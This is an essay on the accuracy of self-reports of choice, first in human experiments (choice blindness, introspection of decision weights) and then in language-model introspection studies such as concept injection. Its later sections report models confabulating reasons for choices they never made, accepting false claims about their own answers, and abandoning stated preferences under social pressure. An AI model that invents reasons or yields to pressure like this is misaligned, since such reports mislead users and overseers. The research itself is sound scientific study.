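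Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, did measure false alarms, though in a different task. Eighty people saw pairs of faces for three seconds. The faces then disappeared behind pictures of playing cards, and people moved a cursor to the one they preferred. The program sometimes swapped the faces while they were hidden. It then revealed the face at the selected position, which people could reject by pressing a button labelled "I actually prefer the other face". They did so in 23% of trials with a swap and 1.6% of trials without one. Rejection was therefore about 14 times as likely after a swap, so it would raise the probability of a swap from 50% to about 93%. Some people may have pressed the button because they had changed their minds, not because they had noticed a swap. Accepting a face was again weak evidence that no swap had occurred, with a ratio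 of 0.984/0.77, or about 1.28.

These ratios also depend on how much people care about the choice. Wu notes that in experiments on moral attitudes, people detected between a third and a half of the changes at the time. If they detect half, the ratio for accepting an answer as one's own could be as high as 2, which raises a 50% probability to 67%. Wu's participants had much less at stake. Their selections agreed with earlier raters' only 56% of the time, so they may have had little preference between the replies in many pairs, and little reason to remember which one they had picked.

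Secret swaps, like devices that lift fingers, are rare in everyday life, so people who say "this is the one I chose" are still nearly always right.

### From swapped faces to moving fingers

Choice blindness is mainly a failure to remember what you just chose, or to compare it with what you now see. Wu's participants had chosen a reply and clicked on it, and their mistake was about which one. The finger-raising case would resemble theirs if someone showed you a photograph of a raised right index finger, falsely told you it was yours from a minute ago, and asked why you had used that finger. You might well invent a reason, but that would not show that you were wrong about having raised a finger, or that you felt nothing special while raising it.

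Vogel and colleagues also tested what happens when the movement itself goes wrong. In some trials, the program pushed the cursor away from the face the person was aiming for and towards the other one. It then revealed either the rejected face or, after a hidden swap, the one the person had wanted.

| | Rejected the face when it was the wrong one | Rejected the face when it was the right one | Likelihood ratio of a rejection |
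|---|---|---|---|
| **Cursor went where the person aimed** | 23% | 1.6% | 14 |
| **Program pushed the cursor off course** | 73% | 59% | 1.2 |

People were much more likely to reject the wrong face when the cursor had gone astray, so they were better at noticing interference with their movement than a change in what they had chosen. But they also rejected the right face 59% of the time, and were very confident that they preferred the other. They seem to have reasoned that a cursor in the wrong place can't have reached the right face. A rejection is then weak evidence of which face a person had wanted, although it would be good evidence that something had disturbed the movement. Wrongly rejecting a face they liked also made people less likely to choose it when they saw the same pair again.

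This suggests that people would more often notice something pushing their finger off course than Wu's participants noticed a swap. But they can still be wrong about details of the movement. In an experiment by Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod (1998), which Aarts and colleagues describe, people tried to draw a straight line on a screen without seeing their hand. The computer distorted the line, so they had to move their hand at an angle to keep the line straight, yet they said their hand had moved straight ahead.

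Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump found a similar division in skilled typists in 2010. A computer secretly corrected some of the typists' errors on the screen and inserted errors into words they had typed correctly. According to Vogel and colleagues, the typists took credit for the corrections and blame for the inserted errors, but slowed down only after errors they had actually made. Their brains had evidently registered which keys they pressed, even though their reports matched the screen.

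## When reports of intention and choice are accurate

The experimenters who swapped replies and steered cursors designed their studies so that the obvious answer would be false. Such experiments can show that people sometimes misreport their choices, but not how often they are right when nobody is misleading them. To find that out, researchers have to measure what led to an ordinary choice and compare it with the person's report of it. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about how to do this.

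### Objections to Nisbett and Wilson

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain their own behaviour correctly when the real cause was noticeable and plausible, because common sense would then point to it. Part of their evidence was that outsiders, asked to guess what would influence someone, gave much the same answers as the people who had been influenced. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that this similarity doesn't show that people lack access to their own mental processes. If you take an umbrella because it is raining, a stranger can guess your reason, but you may still know it without guessing.

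Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, complained that no result could refute Nisbett and Wilson's theory as stated. They also reanalysed an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows and found clear evidence that the participants had access to their mental processes.

In *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, Beauvois and Cambon (1997) repeated part of that experiment with 96 students. Each student read the file of a woman applying for a job as a social worker. The files varied in whether they mentioned her academic record, that she had spilled coffee on someone's desk, or that she had been in a serious car accident. The students rated how nice, intelligent, flexible and sensitive she was, and then rated how much each fact they had read affected each rating. To find the real effect of a fact, the experimenters compared the average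 ratings of students who had read it with those of students who hadn't.

Averages can make accurate reports look wrong. Suppose the spilled coffee leads ten readers to rate the applicant two points nicer and ten others two points less nice. The average stays the same, so the experimenters would conclude that the coffee had no effect and that all twenty readers were wrong to say it had. Ericsson and Simon (1980) raised a related problem in *Verbal Reports as Data*. A participant who has seen only one version of the file can't remember why she judged it differently from people who saw another version, because she never made that comparison.

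Beauvois and Cambon told half the students to form an overall impression of the applicant and the other half to memorise the details. Across the twelve combinations of fact and rating, the correlation between reported and real effects was 0.25 for the students who formed an impression and 0.97 for those who memorised details. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.) The two groups gave similar reports, with a correlation of 0.85, so the difference in accuracy came mostly from how they had judged the applicant. Those who memorised details seem to have judged her by the same common-sense theories that both groups used to explain their judgments. Their reports were accurate, but they may not have needed introspection to give them, and a listener who shared those theories would have learned little from them.

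### Reports during a task and explanations afterwards

Ericsson and Simon proposed that people can report what they are attending to, or have just attended to, because it is still in short-term memory. If the question comes much later, or concerns something they never attended to, they have to infer the answer. Many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed asked questions like these. Some experimenters asked long after the event, some asked how people would have reacted under other conditions, and some supplied so much background that people could answer without consulting their memory.

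Reports made during a task have proved much more accurate. In an experiment often cited against them, Verplanck and Oskamp had people state a rule before placing each picture card in one of two piles. When the experimenters rewarded correct placement, people placed about 72% of the cards correctly but stated a suitable rule only 48% of the time, so they seemed to know more than they could say. Dulany and O'Connell pointed out in 1963 that people could have placed some cards correctly by guessing. If they knew where 44% of the cards belonged and guessed the rest, they would have got half of the remaining 56% right by luck, for a total of 72%. In Dulany and O'Connell's own version, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

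People may have felt bound to carry out a placement once they had announced it. In that case, the stated intention would have influenced the act, and a listener could still have used it to predict the placement.

What people report also depends on how they are asked. In several experiments, people learned a list of word pairs faster if earlier lists had given them a useful link between the words. When asked general questions afterwards, they did not mention using the links. Dean and Martin (1966) showed people each item again and asked exactly what had come to mind, and most then reported using at least one link. Fewer people did so after ten extra rounds of practice, which suggests that they had begun to answer automatically and had less to report. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) also found that reports during a decision revealed more about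 its steps than reports afterwards.

Even a good report can leave things out. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who thought such a record "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar distinction in defence of the shoppers who chose among identical stockings. It holds that introspection should tell us about the process of deciding, and that critics have faulted introspection for missing the causes of that process. On this view, a shopper could be right that she compared the fabrics and took the pair she liked best, even though she liked it because of its position. But this defends only some of what the shoppers said, since any shopper who added that her pair was better made than the others was wrong.

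### Comparing reported and actual weights

When people choose between things that differ in several ways, an experimenter can work out from their choices how much each difference mattered to them. A common model is

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)))

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the scores of options A and B on attribute i, such as the size of a home, and wᵢ is the weight the person gives that attribute. The formula multiplies each of A's advantages or disadvantages by its weight and adds the results. If the total is zero, the person chooses A half the time. The higher the total, the closer the probability of choosing A gets to 1.

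Suppose a woman chooses between many pairs of homes that differ only in size and kitchen quality, each scored from 0 to 1. She makes these choices:

| Home A compared with home B | How often she chooses A |
|---|---|
| 0.5 higher on size, same kitchen score | 82% |
| 0.5 higher on size, 0.6 lower on kitchen | 71% |

In the formula, a probability of 82% requires a total of 1.5. Only size differs in the first row, so its weight is 1.5/0.5, or 3. A probability of 71% requires a total of 0.9. Size again contributes 1.5, so the kitchen must contribute −0.6, which makes its weight 1. Size therefore mattered three times as much to her as the kitchen.

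We can then ask her how much she cared about each attribute, on a scale from 0 to 100. Her report matches her choices if she answers 75 for size and 25 for the kitchen, but not if she answers 25 and 75, because someone with weights of 1 and 3 would have chosen home A in the second row only 21% of the time. Only the ratio of the weights matters here, because their overall size also depends on how consistently she chooses.

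*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) used this method with nine attributes. People in the United States made 100 choices, either between imaginary homes or between real films. Those who chose between films then had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. The experimenters told everyone to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later. Afterwards people rated how much they had cared about each attribute and in which direction. They also said whether they had used any of three shortcuts: relying on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they considered, or noting only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much.

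The researchers then tested whether observers could answer as accurately as the participants had. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one original participant and answered the same questions about that person, with a bonus for accuracy.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People choosing** | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| **Average correlation of reported and actual weights** | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
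| **Without those who used one attribute** | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| **Observers' average correlation** | about 0.63 | no observers | about 0.32 |
| **Reported all three shortcuts correctly** | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations remained high when these people were excluded. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. They guessed a correlation of 0.44 on average, and none guessed higher than 0.80.

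People knew less about their shortcuts. They gave a completely correct answer between a third and a half of the time, compared with one time in six if they had guessed. Those who had used a shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who hadn't, so the report is only modest evidence that someone used the shortcut.

The comparison with observers is the best evidence here for introspection. The observers had seen the same choices and shared the same general ideas about what people want in a home, yet the choosers described those choices better. The choosers might have drawn on private memories of earlier choices instead. Morris and colleagues doubt this but accept that they have not ruled it out. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when their background was similar to the chooser's.

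These results don't contradict the stocking study. The model had no weight for whether an option appeared on the left or the right, and the researchers excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. A person could report all nine weights accurately and still not know that she tended to choose the right-hand option. The experiment tested whether people know how they used the information they were given, not whether they had overlooked other influences.

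Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People who described themselves as more introspective were not reliably more accurate, so a listener can't decide whether to trust a speaker's report by how well she thinks she knows herself.

At least one study of food choices found much less self-knowledge. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes, and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. But 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights. Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed about 100, so some of the mismatches may come from errors in the estimates rather than in people's reports. The method works for anything that makes repeated choices and can answer questions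 about them, and *Self-Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to language models.

### Whether stating an intention changes what people do

Reports of weights describe past choices. People also report intentions before they act, and an experimenter can test whether forming such an intention affects what they do by comparing cases with and without one. Libet's experiment lacked this comparison.

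The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguished a goal, such as "I intend to exercise more", from an implementation intention, which specifies when, where and how to act, such as "If it is Monday at five, I will go for a run in the park." In a typical experiment, everyone has the same goal, but only a randomly chosen half also make such a plan. In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 of these tests, with more than 8,000 participants. Making a plan improved people's success at reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations on average. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person with a plan would do better than a randomly chosen person without one about 68% of the time.

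Goals on their own also have some effect. In the same year, Thomas Webb and Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments in which researchers had strengthened people's intentions. The intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, and behaviour changed by 0.36.

Later work suggests that the benefit of planning depends on the task. A 2013 review of plans to be physically active found an effect of 0.31. Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024) combined 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. In a 2018 experiment with 877 gym members, Mariana Carrera and colleagues found that choosing days and times to exercise over the next two weeks did not increase attendance. People who already go to a gym may have little to gain from another plan, but the result also shows that a stated plan doesn't always change behaviour.

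Alfred Mele uses this research to argue against the claim that conscious intentions never help to produce actions. One of his examples is an experiment with women who wanted to examine their breasts for lumps during the next month. The experimenters asked some of them to decide on a time and place. All of these women did the examination, compared with 53% of the others. Mele concludes that the women's conscious decisions about when and where to do it help explain why they did it.

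A sceptic could reply that the experimenters randomly assigned an instruction, not an intention. The instruction might have set up an unconscious process that produced both the feeling of having a plan and, later, the examination. Mele does not need the intention to be separate from the brain, and accepts that the physical process underlying it may be what caused the examination. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that intentions have no effect, but it does not show that being conscious of the plan was essential. Showing that would require a comparison group who had formed the same plan without being aware of it, and it is hard to see how to create one.

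The other 47% of the women in that group did not do what they had wanted to do, but this doesn't mean they had misreported their wishes. They may have forgotten or kept putting it off. A stated intention can accurately describe what a person wants without reliably predicting what they will do.

### Noticing a swap without mentioning it

Some of Wu's participants probably noticed a swap and let it pass. People may not want to accuse an experimenter of a trick, or may not care enough to argue. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments that tested this, with 41 and 23 people. In the first, people chose the more beautiful of two photographs on each of 30 trials. On 16 of the trials, they then explained their choice while looking at a photograph on the screen, and on eight of those it was the one they had rejected. An eye-tracker measured their pupils, which widen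 when people are surprised. At the end, the experimenters told people about the swaps and asked them to identify the trials where they had happened.

In both experiments, people noticed swaps that they did not mention at the time, and their pupils widened more on swapped trials whether or not they mentioned the swap. The researchers consider these findings conclusive evidence that people often detect a swap and keep quiet. Only 11 people in the first experiment provided pupil data for swaps that they neither mentioned nor identified later.

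The pupil results alone may show that the brain registered something odd, but not that the person knew what it was. Some people who identified swaps at the end may also have been guessing, since they had by then learned that there were some. Still, the pupil results are hard to explain if people had kept no trace of their real choice.

Other findings suggest that many people really do miss swaps. In a doctoral thesis, Gabriel Vogel reports that people go on missing them even when told to look for them, so reluctance to speak up can't be the whole explanation. Vogel and colleagues also cite studies in which people later came to prefer the option they had falsely been told they chose, sometimes for at least a week. Someone who had noticed the trick and politely said nothing would have little reason to change her preference. (In their own experiment, swaps alone did not reliably have this effect.)

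People can also learn more about a choice by describing it carefully. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with photographs, but had an expert interviewer help people describe how they had made some of their choices. For those choices, people detected 80% of the swaps. The interview may have given them access to the process of choosing, as the researchers believe, or it may have helped them remember the chosen face. Either way, a person's failure to object to a swap under ordinary conditions doesn't show that they could not have noticed it.

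### Conditions that favour accuracy

People describe their choices most accurately when they chose for a reason they were considering at the time. In *When Can We Introspect Accurately About Mental Processes?*, Kellogg (1982) found this in experiments on learning new concepts. People who learned by deliberately testing hypotheses accurately reported how they did it, while those who learned automatically, from how often things appeared, did not.

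Reports are also more likely to be accurate when the reasons are easy to put into words. Morris and colleagues gave people a table that labelled each attribute, and they warn that people may be less aware of influences that nobody has spelled out for them. A strong preference helps too. In the pupil study, the difference in beauty between the two photographs strongly affected whether people noticed and reported swaps. Reporting before or during an act also helps, because the report depends less on memory and leaves less to fill in afterwards.

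Your choice of the left index finger meets almost none of these conditions. It was a pick, you may not have put anything into words before the finger moved, and the question came afterwards. If something made the difference, it may have been a slight readiness in one hand that you have no word for. Being unable to explain such picks would be very little evidence about whether people can explain why they rented one home and not another. Even in the finger case, the report "I raised a finger because you asked me to" meets most of the conditions, since you had that reason in mind before you moved.

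The good results also may not extend to every serious decision. People in these experiments made the same kind of choice a hundred times, with the information set out in neat tables and little at stake. Someone who marries or leaves a job makes that choice once or a few times, so no experimenter can estimate from her choices how much weight she gives each consideration. She may also have motives that she would rather not admit, even to herself. Morris and colleagues expect this to be a particular obstacle in choices about other people, where someone may prefer not to know about her own biases.

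## What language models report about their own choices

If you ask a language model to name a number and then ask why it picked that one, it will usually say that it chose the number and give a reason. It writes such sentences one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A program turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then computes new scores for the longer text, and so on until the reply is complete. The usual formula is

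P(token i) = exp(xᵢ / T) / Σ exp(xⱼ / T)

Here xᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. If "7" and "3" are the only candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the program draws "7" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, it always takes the token with the highest score.

Models learn to compute these scores from enormous amounts of human writing, in which people constantly say what they chose and why. A model can therefore produce a convincing report of a choice whether or not anything inside it matches the report, so sounding right is almost no evidence that a report is accurate. But researchers can restart a model from exactly the same state as often as they like and change its internal activity while it answers, neither of which they can do to a person.

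### A secret number

Picking a number is much like picking a finger, since nothing favours one over another. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options with the instruction "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." After the model replied "DONE", Shkolnikov asked which option it had chosen. The answers ranged across the ten options.

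A person who says "done" has normally settled on an option by then. Shkolnikov's argument that the models had not goes as follows:

1. A model's internal state depends only on the text it has processed so far.
2. The text was the same in every run until the model answered the final question. (Shkolnikov's program wrote "DONE" itself.)
3. The model was therefore in the same state in every run when it came to answer.
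4. If it answered 3 in one run and 7 in another, the difference arose when the program drew the answer.

If the state had contained a choice of 3, it would have contained the same choice in the run that ended in 7. So the different answers can't be reports of different earlier choices.

The argument does not rule out that the state contained a choice that was the same in every run. A model that always answered 7 might have settled on 7 from the start. That is unlikely here because the answers varied.

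It also doesn't show that models can't hold a hidden choice. In another condition, the instructions included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8," and the models gave about 99.9% of their answer probability to option 8. When Shkolnikov asked for the value listed beside the chosen option, both models got it right in all 160 cases. In a third version, the program drew a choice and added it to the text, and the models' later answers matched it about 99% of the time. So a model that writes private notes before it replies could presumably pick a number in its notes and then report it accurately.

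The models likewise produced an explanation for whichever option the program had drawn. When the text had already supplied a reason (that the option was even-numbered), the explanation used that reason. A reader could not have told from the explanation alone whether the reason came before or after the choice.

These results bear mainly on the timing claim. "I chose option 7 when you asked me to" would have been false in every run where the text contained no choice. But Shkolnikov asked the models to answer with only a number and scored only the ten numbers, so we can't tell from the experiment how often a model would say it had never picked one if it were free to.

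### Running the same choice again

Experimenters can easily rerun a language model's choice under identical conditions, which they can't do with a person's. In Shkolnikov's experiment, the same model could answer 3 once and 7 the next time from the same internal state, so in one sense it could have answered differently. A libertarian would hardly call this free will, because the difference came from a random draw outside the model. The draw usually comes from a random-number generator whose starting value determines every result.

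The alternatives claim is also unusually easy to assess here. Suppose a model answers "7" at a temperature of 0, where no other answer was possible, and also happens to answer "7" at a temperature of 1, where it might have answered "3". The text is now the same in both cases, so the model's state and its scores for everything it might say next are the same too. If you then ask whether it could have picked another number, and draw its reply in the same way both times, a "yes" is equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1. This follows from the design of a model of this kind, whereas for people a ratio near 1 was a conclusion from disputed theories about the feeling of freedom.

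Random draws also complicate the authorship claim. Shkolnikov showed the models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. Sometimes the program drew the false answer even though the model had given the true one a higher score. This was possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, because the program usually discarded unlikely answers before drawing, but in those cases about one answer in five was false. Such an answer is a little like a slip of the tongue, and to recognise it as one, a model would need to compare the word drawn with the answer it had scored higher.

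### A word the model did not write

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether several versions of Anthropic's Claude make this comparison. Each model read a sentence and had to say what word it thought of. Lindsey then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it, a technique called prefilling. When Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say the word, it typically answered, correctly, that it had been an accident.

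Lindsey then repeated the test with concept injection, which means adding the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's internal activity to see whether its reports change. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activity as it was about to respond to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey added this pattern while the model was processing the sentence, before the prefilled word. The model now tended to say that it had meant to say "bread" and made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect across 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern after the prefilled word had no similar effect.

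So the answer depends partly on the model's activity before the word appeared. This is a sensible way to check authorship, because that activity normally reflects what the model is about to say. It also fits Wegner and Wheatley's priority condition. Students in I Spy claimed a stop more readily when they had just heard the object's name, and Claude claimed "bread" more readily when the pattern for bread came first. Both claims were wrong because an experimenter had supplied the thought as well as the action. Without such tampering, "I meant to say that" may be reasonably good evidence that the model produced the word.

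Another possible explanation is that the injection made the sentence seem to be about bread. "Bread" would then be a reasonable response, and the model could accept the word without consulting any trace of an earlier intention. Lindsey checked that the models could still copy out the sentence correctly, so the injection had not overwritten it. But a model could copy a sentence about a clock correctly and still associate it with bread.

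### Reporting an injected thought

Lindsey proposed four criteria that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspection:

- accuracy: the description is true;
- grounding: it depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description;
- internality: this influence runs inside the model and not through text the model has already written;
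- metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before describing it, and does not merely put the state into words.

The models later reported accurately the choices that Shkolnikov's program had drawn and added to the text. These reports did not meet the internality criterion, because the models could have read the choices in their own earlier output. The last criterion is the hardest to test. If someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" only because it was going to say "love" anyway.

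To get around this, Lindsey told the model that a researcher would inject a thought on half of the trials. Lindsey then asked whether it detected one, yes or no, and what the thought was about. At the best strength and position in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't work out the answer from its own words. Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence for the last criterion.

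In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one. The true rate of false claims could still be as high as about 3%. Even at that rate, a correct report from Opus 4.1 would be about 6.7 times as likely after an injection as without one. If half of the trials had injections, such a report would raise the probability of an injection from 50% to about 87%.

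Injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking 20 questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Random patterns rarely produced a detection, even at higher strength. The detection rate was still 18% in another version, where the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and so didn't have to claim a detection to mention the injected concept.

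An injected concept is not a choice, so these results don't directly support any of the four claims. They matter because a model's report of its own choice can tell us more than the text does only if its self-reports can depend on what is happening inside it.

### Detecting something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. They repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Under the most favourable conditions, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it never named the right concept in more than 13.9%. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time. If the model had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses should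 have been related to it.

Lederman and Mahowald also put the concept word into the conversation beforehand, as a prefilled reply. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its rate of detection by up to 11.4. They conclude that a model detects the disturbance by one process and then arrives at the concept by another. An injected pattern for bread makes a model more likely to talk about bread, so it will sometimes name the right concept without having recognised it. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may know something has affected them and then guess what it was.

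Their controls were less reassuring than Lindsey's. During injections, Qwen also agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed with either of these claims in the same conditions, so a tendency to agree to strange suggestions may explain some of the effect, but not all of it.

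Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a smaller Qwen model had more information about the concept, which they injected earlier in the conversation and removed before asking any questions. They then gave the model a list of nine concepts and looked at its internal scores shortly before the final answer. In the most favourable conditions, these scores picked out "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that this test does not clearly separate recognising a concept from merely being more likely to say it.

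The same model's reports can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues simply asked about an injection, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without one and 0.3% with one. After the model had read a document on how it might detect an injection, these figures rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. Even without the document, its internal activity after an injection favoured "yes" until the signal faded in the last few layers, so its "no" was poor evidence that it had registered nothing.

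Training may explain some of these denials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that some patterns of activity in Gemma 3 27B favour the answer "no" by default. An injection sets off other patterns that suppress them, while naming the concept relies largely on separate, later processes. Before developers trained the model to act as an assistant, it claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Training eliminated the false claims, but the trained model failed to report about 89% of weak injections, so its denials were almost no evidence that there had been no injection. When the researchers disabled the part of its activity linked to refusing requests, it reported 63.8% of weak injections and falsely claimed to detect one in 7.3% of trials without an injection.

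### Odd prompts and injected thoughts

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that Lindsey's test can't distinguish a model noticing that someone has changed its thoughts from a model noticing only that something is odd, because the only unusual trials were those with an injection. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but didn't alter its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's main result, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. Both models still failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers.

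When a model says "I detect an injected thought," its report may be good evidence that either the model was disturbed or the prompt was strange, but poor evidence for deciding between the two. Similarly, a person might reliably notice that their finger had moved oddly without being able to tell whether a motor or a cramp had moved it.

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense: the report must depend on something the input alone doesn't reveal, and the model must represent its own states as such, not merely react to them. They think Lindsey's test meets the first condition but not the second. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeds a threshold could do well on the test, and nobody would say it introspects. They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity.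 Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. The people in Morris and colleagues' experiment did better on a comparable test, describing their own choices more accurately than observers could.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it, if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it in the right way. They also set a harder task, in which a model saw ten labelled words and the researchers either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The text was the same either way, so it contained no clue. Three fairly small models named the correct position on 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. The researchers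 also found one small group of components that influenced whether a model reported a change and another that helped select the position.

The models had more specific information than a general sense that something was odd, which would not have revealed where the change was. But Zou and colleagues had selected concepts that the models located well, and they did not test whether a strange prompt could produce the same reports. The dispute with Singh and colleagues is also partly about what should count as "introspection". The reports' value as evidence depends less on what we call the process than on which situations produce different reports.

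All the models in these injection experiments came out in 2024 or 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The two most capable models Lindsey tested did best, but capability did not predict performance well among the others. The 20% figure therefore describes Claude Opus 4.1 under particular conditions and is not a limit on what models can do.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

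Besides testing people, Wu ran a choice-blindness experiment on fifteen language models. Each model compared two replies, chose one and explained its choice. The experimenter then said something like "Great, so you preferred Response A" to a model that had chosen B, and asked it to elaborate. Each model did this for 200 pairs.

Nine of the models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 had chosen Response B and called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it praised A for being direct and criticised B for a confusing tangent.

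The nine best models could be more than 60 times as likely to accept a choice as their own when it was theirs as when it wasn't. The ratio for Wu's human participants was at most 1.10. But the models had an advantage. Their original choice and their reasons for it were still in the text, so anyone who read the conversation could have corrected the experimenter as well as the models did.

Wu then had the models initially give only the letter of their choice, without reasons. Four of the fifteen now accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, so it could be at most about twice as likely to accept a true statement as a false one. Six models still rejected nearly all the false statements. Wu concludes that some models had been checking the statement against their earlier reasoning, and others against the replies themselves.

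Social pressure had a much larger effect. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider, the typical model switched about 91% of the time. Switching is not necessarily a false report, since a model can change to the other reply without claiming to have preferred it all along. Still, the result shows that a model's stated preference may be better evidence of the last thing someone said to it than of how it first chose.

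In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested what remains of a model's choice when it is no longer in the text. They asked models about the latitude of cities and, before the final answer, either left the first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". In both cases, the model sometimes also saw advice supposedly from another model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the first answer was visible and there was no advice, the model never changed its answer.

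A model's earlier choice influences what it says next because the model can read it, as a person can read an old diary entry. The experiments on false statements therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can observe itself choosing. They do bear on whether it correctly reports which option it chose, and on the reason claim, since DeepSeek-V3's new reasons for preferring A can't have been its reasons for choosing B.

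### Weights that the model has learned

A better test of the reason claim would be to ask a model about influences that appear nowhere in the conversation. Plunkett and colleagues did this in *Self-Interpretability*, using the method that researchers had used to compare people's reported and actual preferences. They invented 100 characters, each making a different kind of decision, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. They randomly set how much weight each character gave to five attributes, such as ceiling height or floor area. They then trained GPT-4o and a smaller version, GPT-4o mini, on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training examples.

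The models learned the preferences well. The weights that best explained their new choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute, in separate conversations where they could not look back at their choices. The models also could not guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

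| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model, before learning the preferences** | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| **After learning the preferences** | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| **After further training on accurate reports** | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained each model on correct reports for half of the characters and tested it on the other half. The models' accuracy came close to the 0.80 and 0.86 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes, though the people had nine weights to report and no training in reporting them.

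The reports clearly carry information about how the models choose, but it is less clear how they come to be accurate. The training that gave a model its preferences may also have taught it, as a side effect, to describe itself as having them. The choices and the reports would then have a common cause, and the reports would be accurate even though the model never examined how it was choosing. Similarly, a child brought up to share food may learn to say "I'm generous", and be right, without having thought about why she shares.

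Reports produced this way can still be good evidence. Someone who wants to know how the model weighs ceiling height can use the report whatever its origin. The origin would matter if something later changed the model's choices without changing its self-description. Researchers could test this by altering the weights by some means other than training on examples and checking whether the reports changed too.

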